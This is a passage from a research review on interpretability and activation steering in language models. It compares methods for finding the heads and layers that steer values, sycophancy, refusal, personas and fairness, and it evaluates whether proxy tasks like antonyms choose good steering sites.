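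Chaudhury takes this as evidence that alignment is concentrated in a narrow range of layers, but the study supports this only weakly. It compares one pair of small models, and the tuned model differs from the base in much more than values, including its ability to follow instructions. Chaudhury also used a regression to find which layers' activation differences predict the improvement. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, and it was negative, so larger differences at layer 8 went with smaller improvements. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that layer 8 is the source of the improvement.

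In Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues found that seven of the ten strongest opinion heads in the tuned model were also among the top ten in the base model, but their effects had grown. The tuned model's ten strongest had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. An effect of 1 means that patching a head fully restores the original answer. The answer retrieval heads hardly changed, with average effects of 0.118 and 0.117. For sycophancy, at least, tuning seems to have strengthened heads that already carried opinions rather than creating new ones.

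### Steering one value can move others

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested in *Steering Geometry* whether steering toward one value also affects the others. They used a more detailed version of Schwartz's circle with 20 values and built a vector for each. They steered toward each value in turn and measured how often the model chose answers that matched each of the other 19, which gave 380 combinations.

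The effects on other values depended on how they built the vectors. Some methods, including that of Panickssery and colleagues, use differences between activations on contrasting answers. Steering toward a value with these vectors tended to raise its neighbors on the circle and lower the values opposite it. Other methods train a vector directly to make the desired answers more likely. These vectors steered the chosen value about as well, but their effects on other values were much less predictable.

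The vectors themselves showed the same split. Abootorabi and colleagues compared the similarities between vectors with the distances between values that Schwartz's theory predicts. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation was 0.46 for vectors made with the averaging method of Panickssery and colleagues and at most 0.12 for the trained vectors. The pattern was weaker in the instruction-tuned version, the kind of model people normally use, where the averaging method's correlation was 0.24.

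The reported drop in opposing values under steering may also be only a drop relative to the other values. Before analyzing the effects, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average effect of steering toward each value and the average change in each measured value, so an opposing value that appears to fall may have risen in absolute terms.

A shift between values could matter a great deal for fairness. Universalism is probably the closest of Schwartz's values to treating people equally, and his theory places it opposite achievement and power. If a model acting as a recruiter is steered toward universalism, it might therefore also give less weight to applicants' achievements, which is not what most people mean by fair hiring.

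Steering several values together can also involve trade-offs. When Ma and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B to increase all six of their qualities at once, five rose on one set of questions, but harmlessness fell from 0.66 to 0.60. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) reports that reducing sycophancy in three Qwen3.5 models did not consistently improve their refusal of harmful requests. Random directions sometimes improved refusal as much or more. Researchers who measure only one desirable behavior can't assume that the others will improve with it.

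### Side effects of steering against social bias

Steering can also change outputs that are unrelated to any value. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. In pretrained models, steering made stereotypical outputs less likely, as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes.

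A summary score can hide this. In an invented example, a model gives 50 stereotypical answers, 30 that contradict the stereotype and 20 that are unrelated. After steering, it gives 48, 47 and 5. The number of stereotypical answers has barely changed, but their share of the relevant answers has fallen from 63% to 51%, which looks like a clear reduction in bias. Most of the change comes from the drop in unrelated answers.

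Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes activations for different behaviors point in more similar directions, so a vector meant to steer one behavior also affects others. This explanation is only a hypothesis, but the side effect matters in practice because most models in use are fine-tuned.

Siddique, Khalid and colleagues had more encouraging results in *Shifting Perspectives*. They used part of BBQ, a set of questions that test for social bias, to build eight vectors for different kinds of bias, such as age, gender and race. The vectors improved results by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, but by only 1% on StereoSet, another test of stereotypes. Steering lowered scores on a general knowledge test less than the three other methods they tried did. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a model can keep its general knowledge while steering suppresses unrelated outputs.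 The small gain on StereoSet suggests that a vector tuned on one measure of bias may do little for another.

### How these sites compare with those found on word tasks

Most studies of values point to the middle layers, although *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) found political bias across the layers of models such as Mistral and DeepSeek. The depths of word tasks and values are easiest to compare where researchers studied both in the same model. The Llama results in the table combine the base and instruction-tuned versions.

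| Model | What was located or steered | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Antonyms, best steering layer (Nadaf) | 11 on average |
| | Heads for harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness (Ma and colleagues) | Mostly middle |
| | Effect of a user's opinion (Chen and colleagues) | From about 12 |
| | Answer retrieval heads (Chen and colleagues) | 17–31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers) | Change from "after" to "before" (Shan) | 20 and 21 |
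| | Schwartz's values (Han and colleagues) | Middle |
| | Refusal (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu) | 15 |
| | Sycophancy (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu) | 15 and 20 |

In Llama, the best layer for steering antonyms is close to where a user's opinion begins to affect the answer. This gives little support for using antonyms to choose a layer for steering values. *From Stories to Features* found that steering works in the middle layers for many features, so a search on antonyms could be expected to lead there. Two of the three layers that Niranjan and colleagues chose were well before the middle anyway.

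Comparing individual heads would be a better test, but no published study appears to have measured the overlap between function-vector heads and value heads. Any such measurement would need to account for chance overlap. The top 15% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B is about 154 of 1,024, so a set that large would contain one or two of any ten heads by chance. Chance overlap would be higher if both kinds of head cluster in the middle layers.

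The closest measurements compare socially relevant behaviors with each other. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), Pandey ranked heads in twelve models for sycophancy and for stating falsehoods. The two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%. Chen and colleagues argue that these heads probably reflect whether a statement is true rather than what the user believes, because Pandey found them by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports a notable overlap between heads involved in hallucination (making up false information) and those involved in refusal. Related behaviors can evidently share many heads, but neither study compares these behaviors with a task like antonyms.

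Some indirect evidence suggests that opinion heads and function-vector heads do different jobs. A function vector still works in an unrelated prompt. But when Chen and colleagues copied an opinion head's output from one question to an unrelated one, it did little to make the first user's wrong answer more likely, with only about a fifth of the effect of an answer retrieval head. They conclude that opinion heads mainly point to something in the current prompt, such as the option the user prefers, and that later heads look up the answer. In working across unrelated prompts, a function vector is more like the output of the answer retrieval heads, which Chen and colleagues found were not specific to sycophancy.

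## Do sites found on the target behavior steer it better?

Steering usually works better on heads found by searching on the target behavior than on heads picked at random. The best evidence comes from Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, who searched for the heads behind three behaviors that show up over whole answers. But the advantage depends on the search and steering methods, and for one of the three behaviors, random heads could work perfectly.

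### Scoring a whole answer

Their method, generative causal mediation, weakens the main argument for a proxy task, because the search needs neither a one-word answer nor a judge. To find the heads that make a model write in verse, they give it the same question twice, once with an instruction to respond in prose and once with an instruction to respond in verse, and save both answers. They then run the model on the prose prompt, replace one head's output with its output from the verse prompt, and measure how probable the two saved answers have become:

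score of a head = log P(verse answer | prose prompt, head patched) − log P(prose answer | prose prompt, head patched)

The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A head can therefore score well by making many tokens slightly more likely. For example, raising the log probability of each of 100 tokens by 0.05 adds 5 to the score. The formula doesn't subtract the difference in log probability between the two answers without patching, but that difference is the same for every head, so subtracting it wouldn't change the ranking.

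Each behavior had 50 pairs of prompts. For refusal, one prompt asks how to plant a flower and the other asks how to plant a bomb, and the aim is to make the model refuse the harmless request. For sycophancy, the user loves or hates a haiku and asks for a critique, and the aim is to make the model more critical of a poem the user loves.

### Heads chosen by patching, by probes and at random

The study compared heads chosen this way with heads chosen by probes and with random heads, in Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, OLMo-2-13B and SOLAR-10.7B. Another language model judged the steered answers. An answer counted as a success only if it got top marks for showing the behavior, staying on topic and being fluent.

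Steering meant adding the average difference between a head's outputs on the two kinds of prompt. The experiments covered ten steering strengths and twelve shares of heads, from 1% to 100%. The table shows the average success rate over all 120 settings for six of the nine combinations of model and behavior.

| Model and behavior | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by probes | Random heads |
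|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, inducing refusal | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, reducing sycophancy | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| SOLAR, inducing refusal | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| SOLAR, reducing sycophancy | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| SOLAR, writing in verse | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| OLMo, writing in verse | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Patching had no significant advantage over probes for refusal in OLMo. Probes did better in several cases when the researchers overwrote each head's output with a scaled average from the target prompts, instead of adding a difference. Probes then scored 0.45 to patching's 0.20 for verse in Qwen, 0.33 to 0.13 for verse in SOLAR, and 0.61 to 0.46 for sycophancy in SOLAR. The best way to choose heads therefore depends partly on how one then changes their outputs.

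A search on the target behavior can still do no better than chance if it uses the wrong method. The researchers also ranked heads by setting each one's output to zero and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. Averaged over all models, behaviors and steering methods, these heads scored 0.26, about the same as random heads at 0.27. Heads chosen by probes scored 0.34, and heads chosen by patching scored 0.40. Patching may have done better than zeroing because it is closer to steering.

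### How much of the advantage survives tuning?

These averages include many poor settings, so they mostly measure how well a set of heads works when the setting is poorly chosen. Someone who tunes the strength cares more about the best setting. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report at least 80% success when steering no more than 5% of heads, except for refusal in SOLAR. But for sycophancy, steering a random 3% of heads could succeed 100% of the time. For that behavior, searching carefully for heads may save some tuning without improving the final result.

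The search also helped less when the researchers trained the edit instead of using simple averages. They compared their three search methods against probes and random heads in 18 cases for each steering method. At least one search method was significantly better in 17 cases when they added an average difference, in 14 when they overwrote the output, and in only 8 when they trained the edit. This agrees with Wang and Veitch, who found that trained edits often worked as well at random heads as at chosen ones.

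A larger weakness is that the comparison with probes and random heads reused the 50 prompts used to choose the heads and build the vectors. On new prompts, steering at the heads found by the search succeeded 40% to 80% of the time for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse and only 10% to 30% for sycophancy. The new sycophancy prompts contain experts' opinions instead of haiku. Both the heads and the vectors came from the haiku prompts, so either could explain the drop. Even within the target behavior, then, results from one kind of prompt can fail to carry over to another.

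On some models and behaviors, steering every head at low strength worked about as well as steering the chosen ones, including on new prompts, though it sometimes made answers less fluent or less relevant. Steering the heads from the searches that found the smallest sets tended to cause the largest losses on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while steering all heads at low strength caused little loss, so steering fewer heads isn't necessarily safer. The difference may arise because small sets need stronger steering.

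The researchers ranked heads separately for refusal, sycophancy and verse, but they don't report how far the rankings overlap, and they don't steer one behavior at the heads found for another. Testing this would take fairly little extra work, because they already had the rankings, the vectors and the judge. For future work, they suggest the related question of whether single-token and long answers lead to the same sites.

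### Searching on one-word replies

In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) used single-word replies to find where to steer, then steered whole messages. They are apparently the same three researchers who used antonyms to choose layers for steering fairness, but in this study the short task resembled the target behavior.

Their method, STAR (Steering via Attribution and Representation), starts with 64 unfinished exchanges. In one, Person A says that floods have destroyed entire villages, and Person B's reply begins with "That's". An empathetic reply would continue with a word like "devastating" rather than one like "fine". STAR uses gradients to estimate how much patching each head of Llama-3.1-8B would shift the model toward the better word, then adds up the scores in each layer. Layer 2 scored highest for emotional support and for making counter-offers in a negotiation,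 layer 3 for sharing one's own feelings, and layer 4 for polite bargaining.

The researchers built a vector at the chosen layer from longer supportive and dismissive messages. For the emotional tasks, they added it at the last 15 tokens. Human raters gave the steered replies an average of 3.53 out of 5, compared with 2.76 for replies steered at every layer and token, and 2.54 for unsteered replies.

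The comparison by Chebrolu and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that finding the right location is central to steering social behavior. Adding a vector at all 32 layers is a much larger intervention than adding it at one, and they describe tuning the strength only for the localized version. A weaker vector at all layers might have done better. They also tried no other single layer, so we don't know whether layer 2 works better than layer 12. Each condition had only 10 to 46 replies, and they report no significant advantage over the unsteered model in the main text.

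The early layers are also surprising, since most studies of values point to the middle layers. This may be because the corrupted prompts were other prompts from the set, so their words differed too. The embedding (the initial vectors for the words) was among the strongest contributors on the emotional tasks. The embedding can't represent how a reply fits a conversation, so the search may partly have found where the words enter the model.

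We can't credit steering for the much stronger results in longer conversations. The share of positive replies rose from 0.33 to about 0.78 when the researchers steered both of the model's turns, but it rose to about the same level when they steered neither.

During tuning, steering made the text clearly less fluent. At the chosen strength, an automatic measure of positive sentiment rose from 0.50 to 0.92, while perplexity rose from 18 to 55. The vector also added warmth where it didn't belong. In a casual exchange about sledding with roommates, the steered model wrote, "You have grown up into such an amazing person."

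### Three heads that serve six personas

A site found on one behavior can work for steering another when both depend on the same heads. *Steering at the Source* reports such a case for six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless). In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same three heads ranked highest for all six personas. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also had three heads that ranked highest for all six.

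The team found these heads by comparing directions, without patching. For each persona, they ran the model with system prompts that encouraged or suppressed it, and took the average difference in activations at each layer. In the residual stream, the direction of this difference turned sharply at one attention layer and then stayed nearly constant. That was layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama. They then scored each head in that layer:

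head score = (head's contribution to the persona vector) · (whole attention layer's persona vector)

The heads' contributions sum to the layer's vector, so the scores sum to that vector's squared length. A head with a large score supplies much of what the layer adds in the persona's direction.

The team built a separate vector for each persona and measured how strongly the model could express it while keeping a coherence score of at least 80 out of 100. For humor in Qwen, steering the three heads gave an average score of 60.7, compared with 29.6 for steering the residual stream just after the attention layer and 17.8 for steering it after the MLP block. The team tested both strengthening and suppressing each persona, for a total of 12 comparisons per model. Steering the three heads gave the best result in 11 of the 12 in Qwen and 9 of the 12 in Llama.

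The three exceptions in Llama were all attempts to strengthen a harmful persona. For hallucination, steering the heads reached 38.5, while steering the residual stream after the attention layer reached 56.3. The most effective of the three heads varied by persona. In two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B, similar heads were spread over several layers.

Someone who had searched only on humor would still have found the heads that steer sycophancy. This supports the use of proxy tasks more than the test in which heads found on strings of letters had about half the advantage of heads found on written reports. But all six personas came from system prompts that told the model how to behave, so the heads may partly carry a general response to such instructions. The overlap may not extend to tasks that involve no persona, such as antonym prompts, or to behaviors that don't depend on style,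 such as a recruiter's unfair decisions.

### Trying a small dose first

Another option is to skip the search for important parts and steer the target behavior weakly at each candidate site. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of weak steering predicts the effect of stronger steering.

One study took 3,000 questions from nine datasets and built directions for each question that separated a right answer from a wrong one. It added these directions at layers 7 and 11 of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A larger dose of a direction counted as effective if it moved the model's preference between the answers further than 95% of random directions did. The study also checked whether the larger dose damaged answers to related or general questions.

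The task was to forecast these outcomes at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5. The metric was AUROC, the probability that a forecast ranks a case where the outcome occurs above one where it doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect forecast would give 1.

| Information used for the forecast | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Preferences without steering, plus the method, layer and subject | 0.686 |
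| The same, plus measures of static localization | 0.688 |
| The same as the first row, plus the effect of a dose of 0.1 | 0.848 |

The trial dose was almost as useful, with a score of 0.841, when Jing and colleagues tested the forecasts on entire datasets they had left out. They found the same pattern in two other small models.

However, static localization here mainly means measuring how cleanly the activations for right and wrong statements separate. It doesn't include activation patching, so the result doesn't show that patching would add equally little. It is also not very surprising that a small push predicts the effect of a larger one in the same direction at the same layer. The experiments measured preferences between given answers, and steering did not reliably correct wrong answers in free writing.

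The method is still attractive because it tests the intervention the researcher plans to use. In a trial on 100 new questions, a program tried two weak doses, then chose a final strength or left the model alone. This took about 2.6 tests per case instead of 26. Compared with always using one fixed strength, it reduced damage to related answers from 6.0% to 1.8% of cases when weakening an answer, and from 5.2% to 2.2% when strengthening one. To steer fairness, a researcher could score a small dose by how far it shifts the model's preference between two applicants, without a judge reading a whole story.

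### Seventeen heads and bad medical advice

An exploratory experiment posted on a forum in 2026 suggests that a search in a narrow format can find heads that also matter in free writing. It used a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The experimenter ran this model and the original on the same questions, then copied activations from the original into the fine-tuned model.

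The search began with 1,008 parts (784 heads and 224 slices of MLP blocks). The experimenter scored parts on a small set of multiple-choice medical questions, then added them one at a time, keeping each part that improved the result without lowering the score on a science test too much. The search ended with 17 heads in layers 12 to 19.

The test used written answers to 36 new medical questions. A language model that wasn't told which version had written each answer rated 3 of the fine-tuned model's answers as safe, compared with 27 after the experimenter copied in the 17 heads and 30 for the original model. The format changed between the search and the test, but the behavior and the subject stayed the same, so the two were much more alike than antonyms and hiring are.

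The numbers come from one random seed, and the experimenter calls them worked examples rather than measurements. The comparison with 17 random parts covered only the multiple-choice questions. On those, the chosen heads raised the safe answer's lead by 8.0 logits, and the random parts raised it by 1.5. The chosen heads also raised the right answer's lead on unrelated science questions by 4.3 logits, so some of the gain may not be specific to medical advice.

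A single direction did much less than copying in the heads. When the experimenter reduced the difference between the two models to a single direction and removed it from the fine-tuned model, only 10 of 36 answers were safe. Adding the direction to the original model cut the safe answer's lead on multiple-choice questions from 25.1 logits to −0.2. But 9 of 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 12 after adding a random direction, so the multiple-choice score alone would have greatly overstated the direction's effect.

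In a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the first search had almost no effect because the limit on changes to the science score was too strict. With a looser limit, the search found 14 parts, and the number of safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30. The original model gave 24 safe answers.

### How to test a borrowed site

A full test of the step from antonyms to fairness would combine the controls that these studies used separately. It would have five steps.

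1. Divide the fairness prompts into three sets, one for finding sites and building vectors, one for tuning and one for the final test.
2. Choose equally large sets of heads by patching on antonyms, by patching on fairness, by training probes on fairness and at random. Separately, steer the residual stream at every layer.
3. Build a fairness vector at each site from the same examples. Otherwise, one site could win because its vector is better.
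4. Tune the strength at every site over the same range, relative to the typical size of the activations there. Keep the setting with the largest gain whose side effects stay within a fixed limit.
5. Measure the gains and side effects once on the final set.

The random heads should include some sets from the same layers as the antonym heads and some from anywhere in the model. If random heads from the same layers do as well as the antonym heads, the search found useful layers but not useful heads. Niranjan and colleagues kept only the layer numbers from their antonym search, and the sweep over layers tests that choice. A set of heads found with plurals would show whether the result depends on searching with antonyms.

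Checks on other abilities need to be broad. In the forum experimenter's separate search for sycophancy, the three highest-scoring heads all passed a check that used a science test, but removing any one of them lowered the model's agreeableness from 99% to between 51% and 82%.

In this invented example, a model reads stories about two applicants, and its decision is fair if it hires the better-qualified one. Steering at each site stays within the limit on side effects.

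| Where the researcher steers | Fair decisions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60% | – |
| Random heads, average of many sets | 68% | 8 |
| Heads found on plurals | 71% | 11 |
| Heads found on antonyms | 72% | 12 |
| Heads found by probes on fairness | 74% | 14 |
| Heads found by patching on fairness | 78% | 18 |
| Best layer in the sweep | 80% | 20 |

The antonym heads achieve 12 of the 20 points available, or 60% of the best gain. That sounds respectable, but random heads achieve 40%. A fairer measure compares each site with random choice:

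(gain at the antonym heads − gain at random heads) / (best gain − gain at random heads) = (12 − 8) / (20 − 8) = 33%

The antonym search therefore gives a third of the improvement that the best choice gives over a random one. Heads found on plurals give a quarter, so most of the antonym search's benefit is not specific to antonyms.

Small tests would not reliably tell these results apart. Distinguishing a gain of 12 points from one of 8 would take about 2,000 stories per site if each site had its own stories, or fewer if all sites shared the same ones. The researcher should also pick the best layer on the tuning set and measure its gain on the final set. If the same stories were used for both, the highest of the 32 gains would likely be partly luck, and the antonym heads would look worse by comparison than they are.

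A researcher who uses a proxy task to choose the layer still has to score fairness to tune the steering strength. With 32 layers and five strengths, a full sweep takes 160 tests. Testing every layer once at low strength, then trying five strengths at the most promising one, takes 37. Trying five strengths only at the layer found on antonyms takes 5. The antonym search therefore saves at most 32 short tests compared with testing every layer at low strength first, and the search itself also takes time.
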